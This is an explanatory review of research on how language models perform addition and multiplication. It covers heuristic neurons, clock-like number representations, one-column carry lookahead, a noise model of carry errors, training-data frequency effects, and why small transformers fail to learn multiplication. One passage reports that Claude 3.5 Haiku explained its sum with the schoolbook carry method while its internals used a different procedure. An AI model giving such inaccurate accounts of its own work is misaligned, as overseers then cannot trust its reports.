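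The researchers then plotted when each of these neurons fired. One neuron active for 226 − 68 = 158 fires for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180. Others fire when one of the numbers is even, or when a number or the answer leaves a certain remainder when divided by a given number. Each neuron raises the scores of the matching answers a little. Together, such rules can be precise. Of the 31 whole numbers from 150 to 180, only 158, 168 and 178 end in 8. If the rules that narrow the range further are too weak, 168 is a likely error.

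Nikankin and colleagues assigned 91% of the most important neurons to types of rule. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points on the problems to which that rule applied, and by less on other problems. One would expect this from pattern matching. Some accuracy remained because several unrelated rules support each answer.

The model had more neurons whose rules matched the sum when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly, which contradicts the hypothesis that it might fail where few rules applied. But when it answered wrongly, those neurons together raised the correct answer's score slightly less. So the model has rules for the sums it gets wrong, but their combined scores sometimes favour the wrong number.

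The researchers defined the types of rule themselves after looking at the plots, and they counted a neuron as following a rule if the neuron and the rule overlapped by more than 60%. They acknowledge that this may impose human categories on the network. A neuron that fires for every answer ending in 8 could be following a separate rule of thumb, or it could be part of a clock.

### How rules can add up to a clock

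Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, gave evidence that it can be part of a clock. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP that do most of that layer's addition. When they switched these neurons off, accuracy on sums of numbers from 1 to 100 fell from 95% to 24%. When they switched off all the other neurons in that MLP, accuracy fell only to 86%, mostly because of sums of two large numbers.

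The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron on its own fires in a repeating pattern, like one of Nikankin and colleagues' rules. Within a group, the neurons' contributions add up to an arrow that points to the right place on a clock face. The group for odd and even has two neurons. When the researchers switched off only those two, probability moved from the correct answer to its neighbours.

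The model uses the same neurons for other tasks. For "What month is six months after August?", it first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues showed this by copying the hidden state from a question about months into a plain addition problem, which made the model write 14. Even for questions the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the copied state produced the right sum, 30, in 63% of trials.

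The same mechanism handles months, weekdays, hours and plain sums, so it is as general as an algorithm. But the model sometimes wrote 114 where it should have written 14. The researchers suggest that the model has no need to represent hundreds when it works with months.

This result only partly resolves the disagreement. In its study of 36 + 59, Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) found components that respond to numbers beginning with particular digits, which do not fit the wave description. *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a division of work by digit position. It tested four models on three-digit sums without carries and found separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds.

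In one of their examples, 347 + 231 = 578, copying in the units group from 261 + 512 = 773 changed the answer to 573. They found such groups even in models that read 347 as a single token. In Llama 3 8B, the swap produced exactly the expected answer in 51% of trials for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. In the larger Llama 3 70B, the rates were 24%, 15% and 33.5%.

Baeumel and colleagues take this as evidence of a structured method rather than rules of thumb alone. But the method may be less tidy than that suggests, because the groups for addition in Llama 3 8B together include an average of 60.3% of a layer's neurons, whereas Nikankin and colleagues needed only about 1.5%. Baeumel and colleagues chose neurons whose activity varied with a digit, while Nikankin and colleagues chose those that changed the answer.

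### Two paths to 36 + 59

Ameisen and colleagues traced one sum, 36 + 59, through Claude 3.5 Haiku. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so they trained a replacement for the MLPs built from millions of components, called features, that each respond to something more recognizable. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of which features influenced which others, then tested it by suppressing features and checking what the original model answered.

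The work on 36 + 59 runs along parallel paths:

| Path | Information from the input | Intermediate step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | A number near 36 and one near 60 | Add something near 36 to something near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | A number ending in 6 and one ending in 9 | Add something ending in 6 to something ending in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

A third path, of middling precision, also contributes to the size. Near 92, the only number that ends in 5 is 95.

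The intermediate steps work like entries in a table of one-digit sums, and the network cannot skip them. A feature receives one contribution from the first number and another from the second, and it fires if their total is high enough. Suppose a single feature had to fire whenever the answer was 5, including for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Together, these two sums supply the same contributions as 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so a feature that fires for both of the first pair must also fire for at least one of the second, even though neither equals 5. The network must therefore recognize pairs of inputs before it can recognize an answer.

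When the researchers suppressed the feature for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, as if it were adding two numbers that end in 9. The tens digit stayed right because the size path still worked. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91 rather than the 92 expected from two numbers that end in 6. Suppressing the entry for 6 + 9 spread the model's answers over a range of about 5. When they suppressed the size features, the last-digit path continued as before.

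This arrangement explains how a network can be nearly right when part of it fails. An estimate of 92 is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85, so the size path can be off by a few units and the answer will still be 95. If the estimate slipped to 89, 85 would be closer, and the answer would be 10 too low with the correct last digit. If the last-digit path failed, the answer would probably land in the low nineties with the wrong last digit. Only a larger failure would give an answer that a reader would immediately see was wrong.

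Ameisen and colleagues note that most features in this graph behave like rules of thumb, and almost none represents the full answer before the last layers. They describe the method as several heuristics working together rather than one coherent procedure. They found the same types of feature in other two-digit sums, but they do not report what share of Haiku's sums these paths explain.

The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), reports that the tracing method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. The 36 + 59 graph is one of the successes.

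### The model's account of its method

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. They traced the answer in that conversation too and found the same features, with one path computing the sum's rough size and another its last digit. The model had described the method children learn at school rather than the one it had used.

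The researchers attribute the mismatch to how models learn. A model learns to explain sums from text in which people explain them, but it develops the ability to give the answer directly as training adjusts its weights. Nothing in this process makes the explanation match the method the model uses, so a model's account of a direct answer is poor evidence of how it got that answer. A chain of thought is different because it feeds into the answer.

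The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in text that contains no written sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it was active just before the year, 1995, which is 1959 plus the volume number. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The feature is specific to 6 + 9, but the network uses it in different kinds of text.

### Does one procedure cover every length?

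These mechanisms most resemble an algorithm when each number fits in one token. None of the studies shows the same mechanism working unchanged on numbers of any length, as long addition does. Longer numbers take more than one token, and Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that a model with single-digit tokens must have some further way of combining the digits.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested two Gemini models, Flash and Pro, and a DeepSeek model without looking inside them. It compared their accuracy with a formula for how accuracy should fall as a task gets longer, assuming the model works the same way at every length. On ordinary addition, Flash and the DeepSeek model followed the formula, but Pro did not follow it at all. The researchers suggest that Pro may use different methods for different lengths.

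They then told all three models to split the numbers into lists of digits and work through the lists in fixed steps, writing out every result. They left out the word "addition" to avoid triggering a method the models had already learned. This time Pro followed the formula too. The result fits their explanation, but it does not show which methods Pro used when it could add in its own way.

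## Why do carries go wrong?

When an answer takes several tokens, the model has to account for a carry at each step from columns it has not written yet. The close carry errors that Bie and colleagues counted arise at this step.

Writing the units first would make carrying much easier for a language model. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026), a study of networks that can fill in the digits of an answer in any order, explains why. Suppose the digits in a column add up to 9. If the model has just written 0, a carry came into that column and another goes out to the next. If it has written 9, there is no carry. The model therefore only has to look back one column, however long the sum. A model that starts with the leading digit can't do this because it hasn't yet written the digits to the right.

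### One column of lookahead

In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) tested how far ahead models look. They used Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which write one digit per token, and Llama-3-8B, which writes up to three. For sums such as 147 + 255, they trained probes to read each digit of the answer from the hidden state when the model produces the first token.

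In the models with single-digit tokens, the probes read the hundreds digit well and the tens digit less well. They got the units digit right less than 24% of the time at every layer, compared with about 10% for guessing. In Llama-3-8B, which has to produce all three digits together, the probes could read all of them.

The researchers proposed that the models use a rule of thumb that predicts each carry from only the next column to the right. That column determines the carry unless its digits add up to 9, as the tens digits do in 147 + 255. In that case, the rule gives a carry of 0 or 1 at random.

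To test the rule, they wrote 100 sums of each of five kinds and counted how often the first digit was right:

| Example | Carries | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 231 + 124 = 355 | None | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| 236 + 125 = 361 | Units to tens only | 100% | 96% | 99% |
| 252 + 163 = 415 | Tens to hundreds | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| 246 + 155 = 401 | Units to tens to hundreds | 77% | 68% | 94% |
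| 256 + 142 = 398 | None, but the tens make 9 | 71% | 75% | 80% |

The models had trouble only where the tens digits add up to 9, as the rule predicts. Even there, they all did better than a random pick, which would be right half the time, so they must get some information from the units column.

When a model got the first digit wrong, the digits that followed often made the answer more plausible. For 246 + 155, a model that started with 3 tended to write 391, which is off by 10, rather than 301, which is off by 100. For 256 + 142, a model that started with 4 tended to write 400, which is off by 2.

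Baeumel and colleagues treat the rule as an upper limit on accuracy. They calculate that it gets 97.4% of first digits right when adding two numbers, because it fails half the time when a column sums to 9, one of 19 possible sums. This treats all 19 as equally common, but 9 is the most common, so with random digits the rule would get 95% right. Gemma-2-9B got 98.8%, so the rule is not a strict limit for that model.

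The rule does explain why adding more numbers is harder. With four numbers, the carry can be as large as 3, and a column whose digits add up to 28 might pass on 2 or 3. The researchers calculated that the rule gets the first digit right 88% of the time with four numbers, 66% with eight and 54% with eleven. Mistral and the Gemma models stayed close to the predicted accuracy up to about eight numbers, then fell below it.

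The researchers also changed a carry directly. *Modular Arithmetic*, the same group's earlier study, had found neurons in Gemma-2-9B that handle the tens digit. They copied these neurons' activity from 347 + 482, where the tens carry, into 347 + 231 = 578, where they don't. Over 200 such swaps, the probability of the original hundreds digit (5 in this example) fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of the next digit up (6) rose by 48.8. The hundreds digit therefore depends on the tens neurons, though columns further away could still have some influence.

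Larger tokens did not help models look further ahead for carries. In six-digit sums, Llama-3 writes the first three digits as one token, and the last of those three is the difficult one. Llama-3-70B got that digit right 79% of the time without carries, 67% when the next column produced a carry by itself, and 48% when the carry came from two columns away. Since it often erred even without carries, they explain only some of its mistakes.

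Some evidence goes against a fixed limit of one column. *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traced carries to a few attention heads, which copy information between positions, and found that each head handled carries of a different length.

### Carry potential

*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains carry errors as a matter of degree rather than a fixed limit. In this account, the network estimates the total of all the columns to the right, but the estimate is slightly off.

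They gave Qwen3-4B, a small 36-layer model that encodes each digit as a separate token, 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers and told it to output only a number. They stopped each answer at its first wrong digit, so every hidden state they recorded followed only correct digits.

For each digit of the answer, they calculated a carry potential:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits one column to the right, r₂ the sum two columns to the right, and so on, with no carries included. The correct carry is Φ rounded down to a whole number. The model, they propose, rounds down Φ + ε instead, where ε is noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point, the chance of a wrong carry is

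P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The first term covers dropped carries and the second covers invented ones.

The formula predicts many errors when Φ is close to a whole number and very few in between. Qwen3-4B's errors followed this pattern. The best fit had a σ of about 0.05 and an R² of 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

One of their examples shows that a carry error can change the answer by less than one part in ten million. The sum 651,507,672,825 + 369,229,089,834 + 294,552,136,401 equals 1,315,288,899,060, but the model wrote 1,315,289,000,060. The first wrong digit is in the millions column. The columns to its right add up to 899,060, so the potential was 0.899 and the correct carry was 0, but the model wrote the digit that a carry of 1 would give.

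"Noise" here means that the error in the estimate varies from one sum to another. The choice of token was not random, because the researchers always took the model's most probable one.

### Three versions of a four-digit sum

The thousands digit of 4,738 + 2,265 shows how the account works. The digits to the right add up to 9, 9 and 13, so the potential is 0.9 + 0.09 + 0.013 = 1.003. This is just over the threshold of 1, so a small underestimate is enough to lose the carry. Changing one digit of the second number can make the sum much safer:

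| Sum | Potential | Correct carry | Chance of a wrong carry if σ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,738 + 2,265 = 7,003 | 1.003 | 1 | 48% |
| 4,738 + 2,365 = 7,103 | 1.103 | 1 | 2% |
| 4,738 + 2,965 = 7,703 | 1.703 | 1 | Almost zero |

These percentages are only an illustration, because σ comes from sums of three long numbers. The formula also fits the inner digits of an answer better than the first and last.

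Wen and colleagues found that σ rose from about 0.05 with three numbers to 0.12 with four and 0.25 with five. At σ = 0.25, the formula gives a wrong carry almost 5% of the time even when the potential is 1.5, as far as possible from a whole number.

With noise of this size, the network would behave much like a one-column lookahead. A change of 1 in the next column moves the potential by 0.1, which is twice the noise at σ = 0.05. A change of 1 in the column after that moves it by only 0.01, so the noise would mostly hide the effect of that column and those beyond it.

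The noise account also explains why the models Baeumel and colleagues tested did better than a random pick. In sums like 246 + 155, where the tens digits add to 9 and the units carry, the potential lies between 1.00 and 1.08. With random units digits and σ = 0.05, the formula predicts that a model gets the first digit right about 69% of the time on these sums, and about 76% on sums like 256 + 142, where the units don't carry. Gemma-2-2B scored 68% and 75%. The close match is partly luck, since σ comes from another model and Gemma-2-9B did better, at 94% and 80%.

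### Repairing a digit from the hidden state

Wen and colleagues also looked for the noise inside the network. They mapped the last layer's hidden states in two dimensions and found ten clusters, one for each digit the model could write next. Within each cluster, states with different carries lay apart. States that led to wrong answers mostly lay in the gaps between clusters.

They then pushed four of these states towards a higher or lower carry. Two correct states, with potentials of 1.62 and 2.36, needed a push of about 0.5 before the model changed its digit. An invented carry at 1.96 needed only 0.1 to become correct, and a dropped carry at 2.00 needed 0.3. Four cases are few, but the errors needed smaller pushes than the correct states, as the account predicts.

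Even when the model writes the wrong digit, its hidden state often contains the information needed for the right one. On a set where the model got half the digits wrong, a probe identified the sum of the column's own digits 89% of the time, choosing from 28 possible values. This suggests that the model usually adds the column correctly and that the carry causes the error.

The researchers used this to build a method for correcting the model's digits. One probe reads the last digit of the column's sum, and another estimates the carry potential. A program then checks whether the model's digit is consistent with both readings. Suppose the probes give 6 and 1.03. With a margin of 0.1, the carry could be 0 or 1, so the program accepts a 6 or a 7 and replaces any other digit with 7. For comparison, the researchers trained a probe to read the correct digit directly and replaced the model's digit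 with that reading.

| Method | Digits right | Whole sums right | Wrong digits repaired | Right digits kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 86.3% | 28.1% | | |
| Consistency check, no margin | 87.3% | 23.2% | 44.4% | 94.1% |
| Consistency check, margin of 0.1 | 89.6% | 32.4% | 30.5% | 98.1% |
| Probe for the correct digit | 89.1% | 30.0% | 31.7% | 97.7% |

Without a margin, the check fixes more wrong digits but also changes so many correct ones that fewer whole sums come out right. Near a threshold, the probe's estimate is too uncertain to justify changing the model's answer.

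The carry is the weak point. In a further test without a margin, the researchers gave the program the true carry, and it got 96.0% of digits right. When they instead gave it the true column sum and left it to estimate the carry, it got only 90.5% right.

Wen and colleagues conclude that models often have the correct potential internally and go wrong only in turning it into a digit. Their repair supports this for a minority of errors. With the margin, about 70% of the wrong digits stayed wrong, which suggests that the estimate itself was usually off. At the fifth digit of the answer, which they studied most closely, the check repaired 96 of 657 off-by-one errors and 12 of 48 others, so it did slightly worse on the kind of error the account is meant to explain. The probes are also small networks trained on the correct values, so they may do some of the arithmetic themselves.

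### What noise does not explain

The account applies to one kind of error in one kind of task. It does not cover misalignment errors, or GPT-J's answers to two-digit sums that were off by 10, which occurred with and without a carry.

The formula does not fit multiplication either. Bolton and colleagues calculated the carry potential for every product of two two-digit numbers and compared it with the errors of Qwen3.5-2B. The errors did not cluster around whole numbers, and the formula predicted them worse than a flat line (R² = −1.74). Potentials in multiplication are much larger, reaching 17 for 99 × 99, and the model also has to compute several partial products before adding them.

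The evidence for addition comes from small models. Wen and colleagues found similar curves in Qwen3-8B, with a σ of about 0.05 on twelve-digit numbers, and in Gemma-3-4B, with about 0.07. Their repair raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on whole sums from 56.3% to only 57.1%, while the simpler probe for the correct digit raised it to 64.4%. Both models write one digit per token, like Qwen3-4B. The researchers expect models with larger tokens to work similarly but did not test any.

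Bie and colleagues' results for large models are compatible with the noise account but don't confirm it. They assumed that a model fails at every close carry with the same probability, whereas noise with σ = 0.05 would make it fail about 50% of the time at a potential of 1.00 and 4% of the time at 1.09. They sorted errors by the sum of the neighbouring column, which does not separate these two cases.

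The formula doesn't explain where the noise comes from either. Wen and colleagues suggest that attention has to spread over more digits as sums get longer or include more numbers, but they did not test this directly. They also compared two versions of a small network trained only on addition. The version with less training had the same bathtub-shaped errors, while the fully trained one kept its digit clusters further apart. Some of the noise may therefore come from incomplete training.

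## Is training on prose the cause?

Part of the noise in a model's carries may come from how it learned arithmetic. A popular explanation of wrong sums is that a language model learns by predicting text, so it picks up what answers look like, such as their usual length and digits, but nothing makes it learn how to compute them. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes a model working on mathematics as a "statistical next-word prediction system being used to solve math problems".

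This explanation combines a claim about the data with a claim about the training task. The data are mostly prose, in which some numbers and formulas are common and others rare, and the task is to predict the next token. If the data cause the errors, a model should be more accurate on the numbers and formulas that are common in its training text, and a network trained only on sums should not make these errors. If the task causes them, a network trained only on sums could make them too.

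### Common numbers and rare ones

Testing whether accuracy follows frequency requires access to a model's training text. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, could test this for GPT-J and two smaller models because the models were trained on the Pile, a public 800-gigabyte text collection. Each prompt gave a few worked examples, then asked the model to multiply or add a number below 100 and a number from 1 to 50, in the form "What is 24 times 18?" The researchers ranked the first numbers by how often they occur in the Pile and compared accuracy on the most frequent tenth with accuracy on the least frequent tenth.

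These are GPT-J's results with two worked examples:

| Task | Accuracy | Gap, by frequency of the first number | Gap, by frequency of the first number close to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 35.9% | 77.6 points | 89.9 points |
| Addition | 88.2% | 16.8 points | 21.9 points |

GPT-J's accuracy on multiplying by 24 and by 23 differed by more than 20 percentage points. Even the least common numbers occurred millions of times in its training data.

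Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim, and caution is justified because common numbers tend to be small or round, so they are often easier to calculate with. Multiplying by 10, for example, is easier than multiplying by 37. Some of the gap would therefore appear even in a model that calculated properly, though this hardly explains the gap between neighbours such as 23 and 24.

Their unit conversion results suggest that a number's frequency in the training data stops mattering when the model has a simple rule to apply. Converting decades to years only requires adding a zero, and after eight examples GPT-J got 99.6% of these conversions right, with no gap between common and rare numbers. Converting years to months requires multiplying by 12, and GPT-J got only 56.7% right after 16 examples, with a gap of 58.7 points.

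### A formula everyone writes down

McCoy and colleagues tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on two equally difficult formulas. One multiplies a number by 9/5 and adds 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit and so is common on the internet. The other multiplies by 7/5 and adds 31, which has no special use. GPT-4 got 33% right with the common formula and none with the rare one. Given 328, it correctly answered 622.4 with the common formula, but with the rare one it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. That wrong answer is only 7% too low and correctly has one decimal place.

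The two formulas give different answers, and the answers to one might be more common numbers. So the researchers ran a second version with inputs chosen to make the answers the same. GPT-4 got 44% right with the common formula and again none with the rare one, and GPT-3.5 got 60% and 1%. Texts for international readers often give a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, so these models may have learned many pairs of temperatures without learning to multiply and add in general.

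GPT-4's results on sorting suggest that a task's rarity in web text is a more likely cause of errors than its difficulty. McCoy and colleagues estimate that web pages mention alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order but 32% into reverse alphabetical order. Web pages mention ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 sorted 82% of number lists correctly into ascending order and 80% into descending order.

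Much of this has since changed. In a 2024 follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues gave the same formulas to a preview version of o1, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before it answers. It did about equally well on both formulas and used about the same number of hidden tokens for each. Frequency still mattered in harder tasks outside arithmetic. When decoding a simple cipher, o1 got 92% right if the hidden sentence was very probable and 47% if it was very improbable.

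The follow-up does not show why the gap closed. o1 was trained on problems with checkable answers, and it also worked through intermediate steps before answering, which GPT-4 had not done. Either difference could explain the improvement.

### A lean towards low digits

Numbers in ordinary text have another regularity. According to Benford's law, the chance that a number from real life begins with the digit d is about

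P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, about 30% of the numbers in many real-world datasets start with 1 and less than 5% start with 9. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, counted the digits in a 22-terabyte collection of training text and found a similar skew. They then tested six open models on seven kinds of problem, chosen so that each digit from 0 to 9 appeared equally often in the correct answers. The digit 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits Mistral-7B wrote, instead of 10%, and the model wrote 8 and 9 too rarely. The bias was stronger in the first wrong digit of incorrect answers.

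To test whether this bias causes errors, the researchers switched off the 0.01% of neurons that most favoured the digit 1, and some errors disappeared. In one example, a model had reached −5,240 in its working but copied it into the next line as −5,241. With the neurons off, it copied the number correctly.

But the intervention also made some correct answers wrong. When Qwen2.5-7B had to find roots to the nearest whole number, about 5% of the problems went from wrong to right, yet overall accuracy fell by 0.8 points, so nearly 6% must have gone from right to wrong. Across four models and four kinds of problem, accuracy changed by between −1.4 and +1.3 points. Shao and colleagues regard the corrections as evidence that the lean contributes to errors. Judging by these figures, either the lean contributes little or the intervention is too crude to measure its contribution. Shao and colleagues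 do not claim that the training text causes the lean, since that would require an experiment that changes the text.

A preference for low digits also does not predict the most common errors in long addition, because close carry errors can make a digit too high as well as too low.

### The same sum inside a story

School word problems mix sums with prose, so they show whether the surrounding words matter. Shrestha, Kim and Ross (*Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2025) took 100 problems from GSM8K, a widely used collection in which about 95% of the numbers are below 1,000. A typical problem asks how much a dance teacher earns in a week. They replaced the numbers with random ones, first of the same length and then larger, up to the millions, and made 50 versions of each problem for each size. The models had to work step by step.

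To separate faulty arithmetic from faulty reasoning, the researchers had GPT-4o turn each wrong solution into a short program that followed the same steps. If the program produced the right answer, the reasoning was sound and the error lay in the arithmetic or in copying a number. They checked 200 of these classifications by hand, and 197 were right. The table gives the share of solutions with sound reasoning and a wrong number:

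| Model | Numbers as short as the originals | Numbers from 100 to 1,000 | Numbers from 1 to 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.9% | 25.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.5% | 5.1% | 38.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.4% | 3.8% | 16.4% |
| GPT-4o | 0.1% | 0.8% | 5.2% |

Arithmetic with bigger numbers is harder for any person or machine that doesn't write out the working, so this trend alone is weak evidence that training on prose is the cause. The reasoning errors are stronger evidence, because they also became more frequent although the steps needed were the same. For the small model Gemma 2 2B, they rose from 24% to 39% of solutions. Shrestha and colleagues suspect that large numbers are rare in the word problems on which models practise. GPT-4o's reasoning errors, however, stayed at about 5%. In a smaller test of 100 problems per size, OpenAI's o3-mini, an early 2025 model that writes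 out long working, made hardly any arithmetic errors at any size.

They also took the individual sums that models had got wrong in the two easiest sets and gave them to the same models again as bare questions. The models now got many of them right. For the smallest numbers, they still appear to have got between 4% (Llama 3.2 3B) and 56% (GPT-3.5 Turbo) of these sums wrong. The researchers conclude that the story around a sum makes it harder.

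The design cannot quite show that, because they repeated only the sums that had gone wrong. If a model's estimate is borderline, almost any rewording may change the answer, and a set made up entirely of failures can only improve. Measuring the effect of the story would also require repeating the sums that went right and counting how many then failed. Their explanation is that models have mostly practised on bare sums such as 36 × 6 and are less used to sums inside sentences. If so, these errors come from too little training on arithmetic in prose.

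### What networks learn about numbers from prose

These studies compare different questions put to finished models. Other researchers changed the training itself, and their results give prose a better reputation.

Zhou and colleagues, whose filtering experiments showed that GPT-2-XL adds with slow and fast waves, also trained a copy of the network from random weights on sums alone. It got 94.4% of unseen sums right, compared with 99.7% for the copy that had first learned to predict text. The copy trained only on sums had learned to approximate the answer but had no fast waves to determine the last digit, and it was often off by one.

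The difference was larger in GPT-2-small, a network with 124 million weights. Trained on sums alone, it got 54% right. The researchers then repeated the training, changing only the number embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that initially represent each number token. They took these from the model that had learned from text and kept them fixed, while the rest of the network started from random weights. Accuracy rose to 100%, and the network learned much faster. All five repetitions gave the same result.

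So the network had learned something about numbers from predicting text that it had not learned from thousands of sums. To find which feature of the text was responsible, Fu and colleagues retrained their transformer several times, corrupting the web text in a different way each time. They then probed each network's number embeddings for remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10.

| Change to the training text | What it destroys | Remainders in the embeddings |
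|---|---|---|
| None | | Clear |
| At most 8 numbers in each passage | Some of the links between numbers | Clear |
| At most 2 numbers in each passage | Most of the links between numbers | Much weaker for 5 and 10 |
| Numbers swapped between passages | The link between numbers and the words around them | Much weaker |
| Every number replaced at random, with the same overall frequencies | All links | None |

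The useful information therefore lies in which words and other numbers appear near a number, since frequency alone was not enough. This weakens the idea that a model trained on text learns only how common each number is.

Fu and colleagues also found that a network can learn the same kind of representation without prose if the answers to its sums take several tokens of three digits each, because it then has to compute each token as a remainder on division by 1,000. If each number and each answer fits into one token, the network can use other methods, and whether it learns to compute the remainders depends on details of the training procedure. Zhou and colleagues used one-token sums, which may be why their network without text did not learn the fast waves. The advantage of training on prose first may be smaller for long sums.

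These networks are all small, and embeddings are only the starting point for a calculation. But training on prose helped in these experiments, which is evidence against it being the main cause of the errors.

### Eighty thousand products and no prose

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer from random weights on only 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers, with no prose. They wrote every number with its units digit first, so the network produced the digits of its answer in the same order as a pupil doing long multiplication.

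A network that had never seen a sentence got less than 1% of new multiplication problems right. About 81% of the individual digits were correct, so a typical eight-digit answer had one or two wrong digits. The network learned the lowest two digits and the highest digit almost immediately and the hundreds digit later, but it never learned the four digits in between. Its wrong answers were plausible because they began and ended correctly, so a model can make this kind of error without being trained on prose.

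The product 8,331 × 5,015 = 41,779,965 shows what the middle digits demand:

| Column | Products of single digits | Carry in | Running sum | Digit | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 1×5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | Early |
| Tens | 1×1 + 3×5 | 0 | 16 | 6 | Early |
| Hundreds | 1×0 + 3×1 + 3×5 | 1 | 19 | 9 | Later |
| Thousands | 1×5 + 3×0 + 3×1 + 8×5 | 1 | 49 | 9 | Never |
| Ten-thousands | 3×5 + 3×0 + 8×1 | 4 | 27 | 7 | Never |
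| Hundred-thousands | 3×5 + 8×0 | 2 | 17 | 7 | Never |
| Millions | 8×5 | 1 | 41 | 1 | Never |
| Ten-millions | | 4 | 4 | 4 | Early |

Write aᵢ and bⱼ for the digits of the two numbers, counting from the units as 0. The running sum in column k is

ĉₖ = (sum of all aᵢ × bⱼ with i + j = k) + carry from column k − 1

As in long addition, you write the last digit of ĉₖ in the answer and carry the rest. The thousands digit depends on all eight digits of the question, through four products directly and six more by way of the carry. Researchers call this a long-range dependency because the network has to combine information from many positions far apart in the text.

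The network had not learned to do so. When Bai and colleagues changed the question one digit at a time, the scores for the middle digits of the answer did not change in some cases where they should have. A probe also did poorly at reading the running sum from the hidden state.

### Why the training stalled

Training changes the weights only in small steps, so it can stop at a local optimum, where no small step helps even though much better weights exist elsewhere. Bai and colleagues concluded that this had happened. Once the easy digits were right, all the remaining penalty came from the middle digits, but it stopped falling. Training for 60 passes through the data instead of 13 made no difference, and a network with 12 layers instead of two did no better.

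Small steps may not have helped because the network gains almost nothing from learning one more part of the calculation until it has learned them all. In the thousands column, for example, if the network has learned three of the four products, the last digit of their total is still a poor guide to the answer's digit, because the missing product and the carry can change it to almost any other digit.

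The same reasoning may apply, in a milder form, to carries in addition. A network that looks only one column ahead already gets most carries right, so the rare sums that require looking further ahead add little to the penalty. This is an inference from the multiplication result, because Bai and colleagues did not test addition.

They found two ways to help the same small network overcome the obstacle. One was an existing method called implicit chain of thought, in which the training examples at first included written working. For 12 × 34, this was 48, then 360, then the running total 408. After every pass through the data, the researchers deleted eight more tokens from the start of the working, until only the question and the answer remained. The network could then answer directly, with 100% accuracy on products it had not seen. In its first layer, each attention head picked out a pair of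 digits and stored their product at an earlier position in the text. The second layer then collected the products that each column needed.

The other way used no written working. During training, the researchers attached a small extra readout to the second layer, which had to predict the running sum ĉₖ at every digit, and they added its errors to the usual penalty:

total penalty = next-token penalty + λ × running-sum penalty

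Here λ is the weight on the second term. The network then reached 99%. As before, it learned the outer digits first, but this time it went on to learn the digits further in.

The University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, a news article about the study, attributes the failure to the lack of an architecture that can store and retrieve intermediate results. But the experiment suggests that the problem was the training, since two layers were enough once the training rewarded those results. This supports a narrower form of the original explanation, that penalizing errors in the next token of the final answer can leave a network with answers that only look right, whether or not it was trained on prose.

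The narrower explanation also has limits. Both remedies require someone who already knows the steps of multiplication to build them into the training. Size is also relevant. Bai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model with two billion weights reached 95% on multiplication after training on it. The larger of their own networks had 12 layers, which is still tiny by current standards.

### Examples, order and layout

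The way training examples are written might also matter. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network from scratch on addition, with the answers written either in the usual order or in reverse, units first. Simple format changes like this could improve accuracy a great deal.

Lee and colleagues also found that after about 1,500 examples, the network went rather suddenly from failing to adding almost perfectly. They explain this by comparing addition to filling in a large table in which the entry in row i and column j is i + j. The table is so regular that a small share of its entries determines the rest, so a method can complete it once it has seen enough of them. Even if long sums are scarce in ordinary text, that need not prevent a network from learning addition, at least for numbers of the size it has practised.

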